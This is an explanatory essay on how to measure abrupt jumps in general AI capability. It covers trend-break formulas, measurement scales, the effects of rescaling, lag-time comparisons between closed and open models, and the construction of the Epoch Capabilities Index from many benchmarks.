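# How to Measure Jumps in General AI Capability When There Is No Natural Unit

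## What it takes to call an advance a discontinuity

A discontinuity in technological progress is an abrupt advance that puts a technology well ahead of its earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collects possible cases from 38 trends, including ship size and lamp brightness. AI Impacts, a research group, made the collection to help judge whether artificial intelligence might advance as abruptly. The group reasoned that if it did, advanced AI would be more likely to arrive sooner than predicted, to shift power suddenly and to be dangerous. In that case, the group argued, researchers would do better to study how to prepare for advanced AI or get warning of it than to predict its arrival date by extrapolating trends.

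Ships have a tonnage and lamps have an intensity, but there is no comparable quantity for an AI system's general capability. Anyone who wants to measure a jump must therefore first build a capability index, meaning any single number that stands for general capability. Much of the difficulty is in building the index, and the arithmetic that follows is simple.

### The AI Impacts procedure

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the method as it stood in December 2019. The researcher first chooses a metric, and any area of technology has several. For machines that remove seeds from cotton, one could measure the cotton a machine cleans per minute in perfect conditions, the cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, or the number of injuries. A new machine may greatly improve one of these metrics and barely change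 another.

The researcher next looks at the records before the new one and decides whether they rose along a straight line or exponentially, by a roughly constant percentage each year. AI Impacts leaned towards exponential in ambiguous cases and did not search for better-fitting curves. The researcher also decides where the relevant trend starts. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, it may be fairer to compare a record set in 1992 with the trend since 1967. AI Impacts calculated the past rate as the average rate of change between the first and last points of the chosen period, rather than fitting a line through all the points.

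Then the researcher divides the new progress by the past rate, which converts it into years, and subtracts the years that actually went by:

discontinuity = (new record − previous record) ÷ past rate − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, a metric stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain is 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. That gain took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

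For an exponential trend, the numerator becomes the logarithm of the ratio between the two records, and the rate becomes the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Suppose the same metric had been growing by a third of one percent a year, which at 600 units is again two units. The step to 800 is then a discontinuity of about 81 years. Changing the past rate affects the result far more than switching from a linear to an exponential trend. If the metric had been rising by 20 units a year, the same 200 units would have been ten years of progress in five, a discontinuity of only five years.

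Because of the subtraction, progress that only catches a metric up to its past trend does not count as a discontinuity. If a metric stays flat for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once, the measured discontinuity is zero.

AI Impacts ignored discontinuities of less than ten years. It called those of 10 to 100 years moderate, those of at least 100 years large, and both kinds "substantial". When earlier records are few or scattered, a new point will often miss any line drawn through them, so a miss is not very surprising. A researcher therefore judged whether each case clearly departed from a well-established trend, and labelled those that did "robust". Of the 88 substantial discontinuities AI Impacts found, 20 were robust.

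AI Impacts left out points with fewer than two predecessors because they have no trend to break. But it could sometimes assess a jump with incomplete data. For the *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century civilian steamship, the group had no long series for the largest ships of all kinds. It did have a series for the Royal Navy, and it knew that a Navy ship had recently been the largest in the world. The record for all ships can never be lower than the Navy's, so if the two had recently been equal, the overall trend could not have been rising faster than the Navy's. Even at the Navy's pace, a ship as large as the *Great Eastern* would not have been expected until much later. Similar reasoning can help with AI systems that nobody tested on older benchmarks.

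### Jumps, slopes and fast growth

The formula measures a level jump: a new record well above where the previous trend would have put it. A slope change is something else, a lasting change in how fast the metric rises. The two may come together. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, broke the airspeed record 19 years ahead of trend, and the record then climbed by 129 miles per hour a year where it had been climbing by 16, according to AI Impacts. They may also come apart. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars the land speed record went from gaining 1.8 miles per hour a year to gaining 164, yet against a straight line through the whole history no single record was as much as ten years early. (Cut the history into several lines, and four records pass the mark.)

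Growth can also be very fast without a break. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships shows eleven discontinuities from 1637 to 1876, each equal to between ten and a hundred years of progress, when measured against linear or exponential trends. None of even ten years remains if the trend is a hyperbola, a curve whose percentage growth rate keeps rising. The apparent jumps were parts of one steepening curve that the linear and exponential trends could not fit.

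Disputes about AI often confuse these patterns. Someone who expects "continuous" progress may still expect it to be explosive, with each system only somewhat better than the last but the time between systems shrinking to weeks. Someone who takes "continuous" to mean "slow" will think the two of them disagree about speed, when they actually disagree about whether a weaker version will come first.

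Recent AI data do not settle which pattern holds. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of separate lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as steeply, so there was both a level jump and a slope change. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well. On the fourth measure, a single straight line did best, but there was only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

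The distinction matters in practice because some safety thresholds depend on a change in slope. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra reported in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a company crosses this threshold when capabilities rise, or look set to rise, at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution plausibly explains the difference. Cotra's colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that the pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled between October 2025 and October 2026.

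Under the AI Impacts formula, such a doubling would produce only small discontinuities. If the pace doubles and a new record appears every three months, each record brings six months of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the three months that passed leaves a discontinuity of three months, far short of ten years. By the third point, AI Impacts would also generally recognise a faster growth mode and start a new trend, after which the discontinuity would be zero. So a finding of "no discontinuity" does not rule out an important change.

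### What the numbers have to mean

The formula uses subtraction and division, and each can give meaningless results with some kinds of numbers. The standard classification of measurement scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who proposed it after a British Association committee had spent seven years failing to agree on whether anyone can measure a sensation. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by how far one can alter the numbers without losing the information they carry.

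An ordinal scale gives only the order of the things it ranks. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1, the softest, to 10, the hardest, but the difference in hardness between 3 and 4 need not equal the difference between 8 and 9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives another example: when people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, going from 5 to 6 may not take as much extra conviction as going from 6 to 7. Replacing the numbers on such a scale with any others in the same order, such as their cubes, would lose no information.

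On an interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, equal differences mean equal amounts. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps remain equal after conversion to Fahrenheit, which multiplies by one constant and adds another. But the zero is a convention, so ratios are meaningless. An object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C. In kelvins, which start from absolute zero, it is about a tenth hotter. Kelvin is a ratio scale, like length or weight, where the only permissible change is to multiply every value by a constant, as in converting inches to feet. Calendar dates form an interval scale, and durations form a ratio scale.

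The two versions of the discontinuity formula require different scales. The linear version compares one difference with another, so an interval scale is enough, because changing the unit or the zero doesn't affect the result. The exponential version takes logarithms of ratios, and Stevens held that only ratio scales properly allow logarithms. Lewis (2026) makes the same point about AI in *General capability*, arguing that the claim that capability is growing exponentially requires a true zero of capability. An ordinal scale can show that a record was broken, but it supports neither version, because the number of years would depend on how someone happened to space the numbers.

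### Why a percentage is not a unit of capability

Most evidence about AI systems comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the score is usually the percentage the system gets right. FrontierMath, for example, has 300 mathematics problems, most of them hard for people. A score of 50% means the system solved 150.

A count of solved problems is a ratio scale, since 150 is twice 75, but it is misleading to read it as an amount of mathematical ability. Lewis observes that a pupil who gets six questions out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but that it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50% better. By contrast, someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres really is about half as fast as a professional, because the measured time is almost the same as what we want to know. Most benchmark scores are more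 like a footballer's running speed, which is just as easy to time but only loosely related to how good the player is.

Scores are also less informative at the ends of the scale. A system that scores zero may still have considerable abilities that the test is too hard to detect, and a system that scores 100% may keep improving without any change in its score. Score gains must shrink near the top, even if the systems keep improving at the same rate.

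In between, the spacing depends on which tasks the designers include. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of a sudden gain of 20 percentage points on FrontierMath, or 60 more problems solved. A new training method may have made the model much better at mathematics in general, or the 60 problems may have been similar and the model learned the one skill it had needed to solve them all. The score would be the same either way, and only examining the problems can show which explanation is right. The paper also finds that even the ranking of models is sometimes uncertain. One version of Google's Gemini 3 appeared to solve about 60% of the ordinary problems but 5% of the hardest group, while another appeared to solve about 40% and 20%, so it is unclear which is better at mathematics.

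Stevens came to class raw test scores as ordinal, along with the hardness of minerals, in a 1959 table that *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces. In 1946 he had conceded that psychologists averaged ordinal scores all the time and often learned something by it, and he asked only for caution about the conclusions. That attitude seems right for benchmark graphs too. A large gain in score is a reason to look closer, but it does not yet show how much capability has increased.

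### The measurer's decisions

The first step is to choose the index, ideally before anyone has seen the jump. With enough metrics to pick from, someone can always find a discontinuity. AI Impacts gave the example of weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street, which rose sharply when the household discovered a cheap grocery store.

Researchers have to choose a shape and a starting date for the trend and justify both. AI Impacts relied on researchers' judgement, while Epoch AI tested its curves on data that had not been used to fit them. The second approach makes it harder to choose a trend that gives a preferred answer, but it needs a longer record than many AI measures have.

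Thresholds used for the history of ships do not carry over well to AI. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. A ten-year discontinuity would therefore need a model about 140 points above trend. Between OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and o3 in April 2025, the record rose by about ten points. People who write about jumps in AI therefore count in months. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports a gain of a little over six months beyond the trend, about a twentieth of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum for recording a discontinuity. One can keep the formula and lower the threshold, but the new threshold should at least exceed the usual scatter of records around their trend.

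A discontinuity should also exceed the measurement error. Epoch AI gives o1-mini a score of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. A gain of five points, the width of that interval, takes more than four months at the recent pace and ten months at the pace of models without reasoning, which is 6 points a year. Estimated rates of progress are uncertain too. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate.

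Last, the measurer has to say what the jump is being compared with. This means choosing which systems belong in the series, which could be every record-setting release, only the main numbered models, or the models of a single company. Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways, one of them designed so that a company could not appear to speed up merely by releasing models more often. The measurer also has to choose which trends in other technologies make a fair comparison. About a third of the trends in AI Impacts' collection contain a large and robust discontinuity, but AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one, and it offers the figure only as a loose upper bound. An AI benchmark that someone picked because its graph shot upwards was selected in a similar way, so it cannot show how often AI capabilities jump.

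## Which conclusions survive a change of scale

Two people can rank AI systems identically and still disagree about whether one of them was a jump, because they have spaced the numbers differently. Suppose one capability index gives each system a value y and another gives it g(y), where g is an increasing function such as the logarithm. Switching between the indices is called a rescaling, and it keeps the ranking but can change the gaps between systems. In Stevens's terms, an ordinal scale allows any increasing g, while an interval scale allows only a change of unit or zero point.

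Nobody has shown which spacing is right for general capability, so it is useful to check whether a claim about a jump would still hold on a rescaled index. Some claims would, and they can be identified with a little algebra.

### What rescaling leaves alone

If f(t) is the best value any system has reached by time t, then rescaling the index by a strictly increasing function g turns it into g(f(t)). A system that scores higher than another still does after rescaling, so every record keeps its date, as does every milestone, such as the first time a model solved a given problem. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends using most benchmarks only as loose rankings or collections of milestones.

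A break in the curve also survives. If f climbs to 10 and then continues from 15, the rescaled curve climbs to g(10) and continues from g(15), which is higher, so it breaks at the same moment. Rescaling cannot create a new break if g is continuous, because a continuous function of an unbroken curve is unbroken. If g itself jumps at some value, it can make steady improvement look sudden, and all-or-nothing scoring of long tasks has a similar effect.

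On its own, this result does not help much with real data, because records rise in steps and every new record is a jump of some size. People usually want to know whether a jump is large compared with earlier ones, and that depends on how the scale is spaced.

The result for slopes is more useful. Suppose progress is continuous but its pace changes from a to b units a year when the index reaches y₀. By the chain rule, the slope of the rescaled curve is g′(f(t)) × f′(t), which is g′(y₀) × a just before the change and g′(y₀) × b just after. The factor g′(y₀) cancels when we divide the second slope by the first, so the ratio is b/a on both indices. For example, if an index speeds up from 2 to 6 points a year as it passes 10, its square speeds up from 40 to 120 points a year as it passes 100, so the pace triples on both.

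This requires g to be smooth at y₀ with a nonzero slope. If the scale has a bend there, the bend will look like a change in the pace of progress. Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, suspects that such a bend explains part of an apparent acceleration in 2024. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. Its tasks include a set of very short software actions and a set of longer jobs. If the longer jobs separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply, steady progress will seem to speed up as the time horizon moves from the first set to the second.

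The cancellation also fails if the level jumps at the same moment as the pace changes, because g′ then takes different values before and after. For example, an index might gain one point a year, jump from 10 to 20, and go on gaining one point a year. Its square rises by 20 a year just before the jump and by 40 a year just after it, so the pace doubles on the squared index but not on the original. In the pairs of lines that Epoch AI fitted to recent AI data, the second line starts higher as well as rising faster, so how much faster it appears to rise depends partly on the scale.

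### What rescaling changes

The size of a jump is the most obvious thing that changes with the scale. Suppose an index rises from 1 to 8 over its whole history and then jumps to 32. The jump is 3.4 times as large as all the earlier progress. If we square the index, the jump is 15 times as large, and if we take the logarithm, it is two-thirds as large.

Rescaling also changes how average rates over long periods compare, because g′ varies within each period and no longer cancels. Suppose an index rises from 0 to 10 in two years and from 10 to 20 in the next two. Its average rate is the same in both periods, but if we square the index, it rises from 0 to 100 and then from 100 to 400, so the average rate triples. Most published rates of AI progress are long-period averages, including Epoch AI's figures of 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for models with it. Comparing the rates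 just before and just after a change would be safer, but would have to rely on very few records.

Rescaling can also bend a straight line or straighten a curve. If the score f(t) always increases over time, choosing the rescaling g to be the inverse of f gives g(f(t)) = t, which is a straight line. The same records may therefore show linear growth on one scale and exponential growth on another, and the latest advance can look very different in size. Lewis points out that if a measure doubles every six months, its gain over the last seven months is always larger than its gain over all of history before that. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is the same in every seven-month period.

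### Counting in years

A jump measured in years stays the same when the index is rescaled, if the old trend is a known curve f. Suppose a system arrives at time t₀ with the value y*, and the old curve would have reached y* at some later time T. The system is T − t₀ years ahead. If an increasing function g rescales the index, the system's value becomes g(y*), and the old curve reaches it when g(f(t)) = g(y*). Because g is increasing, that happens only when f(t) = y*, which is still at time T, so the lead is the same number of years.

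A new record is higher than anything on the old curve, so someone has to extend the curve beyond its last point. The extension is usually a straight line on some scale, and a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another.

Suppose an index stands at 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years and at 32 the year after. Under the rule that AI Impacts used, the past linear rate is the rise from 1 to 8 divided by three years, or 7/3 of a point a year. The new gain of 24 points equals 10.3 years of progress at that rate, and subtracting the year that passed leaves a discontinuity of 9.3 years. If the past trend is treated as exponential, the discontinuity is one year, because the index had been doubling every year and has now doubled twice in a year.

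The same calculation on rescaled versions of the series gives these results:

| Index | Values | Discontinuity, linear trend | Discontinuity, exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 4, 8, 32 | 9.3 years | 1 year |
| Squared | 1, 4, 16, 64, 1,024 | 44.7 years | 1 year |
| Square root | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8, 5.7 | 3.6 years | 1 year |
| With 10 added | 11, 12, 14, 18, 42 | 9.3 years | 4.2 years |
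| Logarithm (base 2) | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1 year | undefined |

Squaring makes no difference under an exponential trend because log(y²) = 2 log(y). Both the new gain and the past rate double, so dividing the gain by the rate cancels the doubling. Any other positive power cancels in the same way. Under a linear trend, the gain becomes 960 and the past rate 21 a year, and nothing cancels. AI Impacts would have ignored the original jump for being under ten years and recorded the squared one as moderate. The same problem can occur with physical units. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a record for speed and a record for energy per kilogram would differ in this way.

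Adding a constant, by contrast, changes the exponential result but not the linear one, so an exponential trend is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero.

Choosing the trend that best fits the earlier data removes some of the arbitrariness. AI Impacts usually treated a series as linear if it did not curve upwards. A researcher following that practice would choose an exponential trend for 1, 2, 4, 8 and a linear one for the logarithms 0, 1, 2, 3, and would find a discontinuity of one year in both cases. The figure of 9.3 years comes from a straight line that did not fit the middle points of the earlier data.

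Still, more than one curve can fit the past, and the larger a jump is, the more its size in years depends on which curve extends the trend. If t is the number of years since the first value, the curve 1 + 5t/6 + t³/6 passes exactly through 1, 2, 4 and 8. It reaches 32 after about 5.4 years, while the doubling curve takes five, so the new record is about 1.4 years early instead of one. A new record of 1,024 would have been six years ahead of the doubling curve and about 14 years ahead of the other.

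### Waiting for other systems to catch up

Counting the months until another system matches the record avoids the need to extend the trend. If a model sets a record in March and a competitor first equals it in November, the model's lead lasted eight months, and rescaling the scores changes neither date. The general idea is older than its use in AI. Sicherl (2011), in a working paper for the OECD, measured the distance between two series as the time between their reaching the same level of a variable.

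In AI, people have mostly used the method to compare closed models with open ones, whose weights anyone can download. *How far behind are open models?* sets thresholds, mostly five percentage points apart, on each of 17 benchmarks. For each threshold, it measures how long an open model took to cross it after a closed model first did. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which crossed several of the same thresholds, on 20 January 2025. For each of those thresholds, the gap is about 4.3 months.

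In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open models had trailed the frontier since January by an average of four months, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Rescaling the index would change the eight points but not the four months. Converting points into months is also unreliable. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months. The measured lag may be shorter because the frontier moves in steps rather than at a steady pace.

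The method works for any two groups. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* also plots how many months each of OpenAI's leading models was ahead of or behind Anthropic at the same score. To assess a jump, one would compare how long its record stood with how long earlier records stood.

The main drawback is having to wait for a lead to end before measuring its full length. A month after a record, we know only that the lead has lasted at least a month. Averaging only the leads that have ended would underestimate the average lead, because the longest ones may still be running. *How far behind are open models?* deals with this by dating each gap to the release of the open model that closed it. This makes it fair to compare today with earlier dates, but it cannot show how long the newest closed models will stay ahead.

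Missing tests are another problem, since a rival that nobody tested may have matched the record earlier. In the analysis, an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether this was likely for each threshold, and the human authors overruled some of its rejections. The comparison is also subject to a winner's curse, because the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky result, and the side with more models in the test has more chances to get one.

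The gap also depends on the choice of test. It was eight to ten months on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, and four to six months on public ones, most likely because developers of open models had trained more closely to the public tests or had not kept the questions out of their training data. The gap also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. Switching to another test can also change the order of the models, which rescaling a single test cannot do.

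Even with perfect data, the time until rivals match an advance is an imperfect measure of its size, because it also depends on how fast they are moving and how easily they can copy the method. Rivals may match a large advance within weeks if the method leaks, or leave a small one unmatched for years if they aren't trying. The measure is useful for estimating how long a company will have a capability to itself, but judging how surprising the advance was still requires a trend to compare it with.

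### A reversal in education research

Education researchers have dealt with the effects of rescaling in a dispute over test scores. Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt found that the test-score gap between black and white children in the United States is modest at the start of kindergarten and widens sharply over the next few years. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2012) asked how much of the widening depended on the spacing of the scores.

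One paper uses a test of three skills that children learn in order to show how the choice of scale can change whether a gap appears to grow or shrink. Children with none, one, two or three of the skills score a, b, c or d. There are two groups of two children. In the first year, one group scores a and c, and the other scores b and c. A year later every child has learned exactly one more skill, so the first group scores b and d, and the second scores c and d. If the grades are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the difference between the group averages is the same in both years. But if the second skill is a trivial step, so that b and c are nearly equal, the gap has almost vanished by the second year. If the first and third skills are the trivial ones, there was almost no gap in the first year and there is a large one in the second.

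Bond and Lang then searched for order-preserving rescalings of real scores that would make the gap grow as little or as much as possible. For one reading test, they measured the gap in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the scores in each grade spread:

| Scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 |
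| Best prediction from an earlier test | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The same children's answers are compatible with a gap that more than doubles or nearly disappears, depending on the scale. In a second survey, of 11,414 children, the gap grew by 0.35 on the original scale and by 0.05 to 0.64 on the others.

One could object that the extreme scales are contrived, because they treat most children as nearly alike and put a few large steps between them. Bond and Lang reply that reading may really develop that way, with children recognising letters and then words. Their last scale is harder to dismiss, because they chose it for how well a vocabulary test taken before age four predicted the kindergarten reading scores. The correlation rose only from 0.32 to 0.35, but the gap now narrowed slightly instead of widening.

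Percentile ranks do not depend on the scale, but they can miss changes in the size of a gap. In the example of the three skills, the percentiles are the same in both years, although the gap may have grown or shrunk. Lewis points out that the ranks of AI models also depend on how companies divide upgrades into releases. A large upgrade raises the top rank by one if it is released all at once, but by a hundred if it is released in a hundred slices.

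Bond and Lang quote the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who warned in 1966 that unequal units do little harm in rough studies of whether two things are correlated, but matter much more in studies of change. Measuring a jump in AI capability is a study of change, and it is especially sensitive to unequal units because it compares one change with another.

### Whether capability has a right scale

Lewis argues that no available index is spaced so that equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. Inferring capability from a score takes two steps, from the score to the skill the test samples, and from that skill to the broader ability people care about. Ranking systems requires only a positive correlation at each step, because the higher scorer is then probably better, but measuring the size of a gap requires both relationships to be almost exact. Even a well-built index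 might measure a system's tendency to answer benchmark questions on a true interval scale and still have an unknown, curved relation to general capability.

Lewis accepts that some spacings are better than others. People can order some gaps without a scale. For example, the United States is further from North Korea in how democratic it is than Iceland is from the United States, but it is hard to say whether China is further from Turkey than Turkey is from Norway. Similarly, Lewis accepts that capability is closer to linear in the Epoch Capabilities Index than in the 250th power of that index. But the 250th power is an absurd alternative, and Lewis thinks a scale has to come much closer to the truth than that comparison requires before its gaps mean anything.

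The best reply is that scales in other fields didn't start with guaranteed equal intervals either, and people came to accept them because they predicted other things in simple ways. One reader of Lewis's essay noted that thermometers based on different physical effects agree exactly only at the points where their makers calibrate them to agree. Even on the kelvin scale, cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Engineers check whether the readings predict what they need to know, not whether the degrees are equal in some deeper sense.

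Psychological testers have long relied on a similar defence. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who devised an early intelligence test, admitted that their test only ranked children, but treated the result as a measurement for practical purposes. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) also cites the textbook writers Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, who treated some ordinal scores as interval ones and held that such a scale should be judged by its usefulness.

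A straight line through past records is not enough for an AI index to pass that test, since a suitable g will straighten any one history. But once someone has fixed g, new data can count against it if the line bends, if other companies' records don't fall on lines of their own, or if the index has no simple relation to quantities not used to build it. A commenter on *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* asked for an example of an axis that was warped to straighten past trends and then predicted badly. One such case would arise if progress abruptly changed pace, as it may have done in 2024, because no smooth rescaling could have kept the line straight through the change.

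In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (2013), Bond and Lang replaced each test score with the average number of years of schooling that children with that score went on to complete. A difference between two scores then represents a difference in predicted schooling. They also corrected for noise in the tests, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. If a test were pure noise, children at every score would go on to complete the same average schooling, and the measured gap would be zero. After the correction, the Black-white reading gap stayed at roughly 0.7 years of predicted schooling from kindergarten to seventh grade. Without it, the gap seemed to grow quickly in the early years, much as Fryer and Levitt had found.

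A constant gap on this scale shows only that later events went, on average, as the early scores had predicted. Schools may still have made a difference, which is what people usually want to know. The size of the gap also depends on the outcome chosen. For example, Bond and Lang found larger gaps when they converted schooling into expected earnings.

Someone could tie an AI index to an outcome in the same way, for example to the work that systems with each score could do. But such a scale can only cover scores that earlier systems reached. Nobody has yet observed what usually follows from a new record score, so measuring one still requires extending the scale.

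Prediction can at least narrow the choice of trend. In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, it rules out the linear trend, which predicts 3.3 and 5.7 for the second and third values. The doubling and cubic curves both remain possible, so a careful measurer would report a discontinuity of 1 to 1.4 years and name both curves.

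## Combining many benchmarks into one number

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a trend. Epoch AI estimates that most saturate within one to three years, which means the best systems score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish them. Harder tests can't distinguish the early models. Tracking progress over many years therefore requires combining old, easy benchmarks with new, hard ones. The ECI combines 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

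The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It adapts item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. A question that only strong students answer correctly is probably hard, and a student who answers hard questions correctly is probably strong, so examiners can estimate difficulty and ability together. Examiners usually work from answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each model's average score on a whole benchmark, because many benchmarks have no more detailed results available.

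### The formula

The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0. A model therefore scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

The slope α_b controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. It is steep if the tasks are all about equally hard, because models then go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a short range of capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 on the published scale. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles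 with a slope of 0.21.

The 2025 version estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, making the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. It did not use release dates or training compute, so if capability rises in a straight line over time, that trend was not built into the fit.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

Suppose model P has taken only an easy test and model Q only a hard one, while model R has taken both:

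| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | – |
| Q | – | 50% |
| R | 88% | 12% |

Inverting the sigmoid turns a score s into its log-odds, ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), which equals α_b(C_m − D_b). The log-odds are 0 for a score of 50%, about 2 for 88% and about −2 for 12%. If both slopes are 1, R's capability is two units above the difficulty of the easy test and two units below that of the hard test, so the tests are four units apart. P's capability equals the difficulty of the easy test and Q's equals that of the hard test, so Q is four units more capable than P, although they have the same score. The formula predicts that P would get about 2% on the hard test and Q about 98% on the easy one.

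The slopes are also unknown, and estimating them takes at least one more model with scores on both tests. Say model S gets 95% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. From R to S, the log-odds rise by about one on the easy test and by two on the hard test, so the hard test has twice the slope. If the easy test keeps its slope of 1, R's ability is now only one unit below the hard test's difficulty, and Q's lead over P shrinks from four units to three.

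Real comparisons work the same way. In the scores Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index, Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, has 54% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. OpenAI's o1-mini has 47% on a mock version of the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Neither has a score on the other's test, but two other models have scores on both. GPT-4o mini has 91% on GSM8K and 7% on the mock AIME, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 has 90% and 1%. The mock AIME is clearly much harder, and the index puts Mistral 7B at 112 and o1-mini at 137.

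Those scores also show that a link can be weak. In log-odds, the step from 1% to 7% is as large as the step from 50% to 88%, so a few lucky answers on the harder test could change the estimated distance a lot. Fitting many benchmarks at once helps, because other models and tests provide indirect estimates of the same distance.

### Shift and stretch

No amount of data can determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so both must be chosen by convention, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Dividing every capability and difficulty by a constant and multiplying every slope by that constant also leaves the predicted scores unchanged.

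Ho and colleagues set both using WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning about language, by fixing its difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI instead sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Those two models were 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals roughly 24 ECI points.

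The ECI is an interval scale, so neither choice affects a discontinuity measured against a linear trend. But the scale has no true zero, so exponential growth can't be fitted to ECI scores. Anthropic also keeps an internal version, the AECI, whose scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

### Where the equal intervals come from

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Other quantities need not rise in proportion to the ECI. When Epoch AI launched the index, for example, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

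Under the index's formula, a given gain in points multiplies the odds of success on any one benchmark by the same factor, wherever the model starts. On ARC-AGI, for example, a gain of five points nearly triples the odds, raising the expected score from 25% to 48%, and another five points raises it to 72%. The intervals are equal in this sense because the index uses a sigmoid as its link function, the assumed curve that turns a gap between ability and difficulty into an expected score. Another curve would space the models differently.

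In an appendix, Ho and colleagues tested an alternative to the sigmoid that rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and is flat beyond those points. They fitted each curve to nine-tenths of the data, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this ten times. The straight-line version explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the sigmoid 86.4%, so there was almost no reason to prefer either based on the data.

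The choice of curve still affects how large a jump appears. With the straight version, going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 60%. With the sigmoid, it takes twice the gain. A model that improves mostly on nearly saturated benchmarks will therefore appear to have advanced more under the sigmoid. Ho and colleagues compared how well the two curves fit, but they did not report whether progress sped up by the same amount under both. Anyone who relies on the size of a jump should check this.

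Having many benchmarks restricts the spacing somewhat, because the same curve has to fit all of them and a badly warped scale would make some fit poorly. But each benchmark has its own slope, which can hide a gradual warp. If the scale gave too many points to every gain among strong models, the hard benchmarks would appear to have shallower slopes. Only a benchmark that covers a wide range of ability could reveal the problem, and even WeirdML is informative over only part of the range between the models of early 2023 and those of late 2026. Comparing nearby models on the ECI is therefore much safer than comparing a ten-point gain in 2023 with a ten-point gain now.

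### What the 2025 paper found

After leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of what a complete table would contain. They used these scores to estimate 253 numbers: a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark except WinoGrande, whose two values they had fixed.

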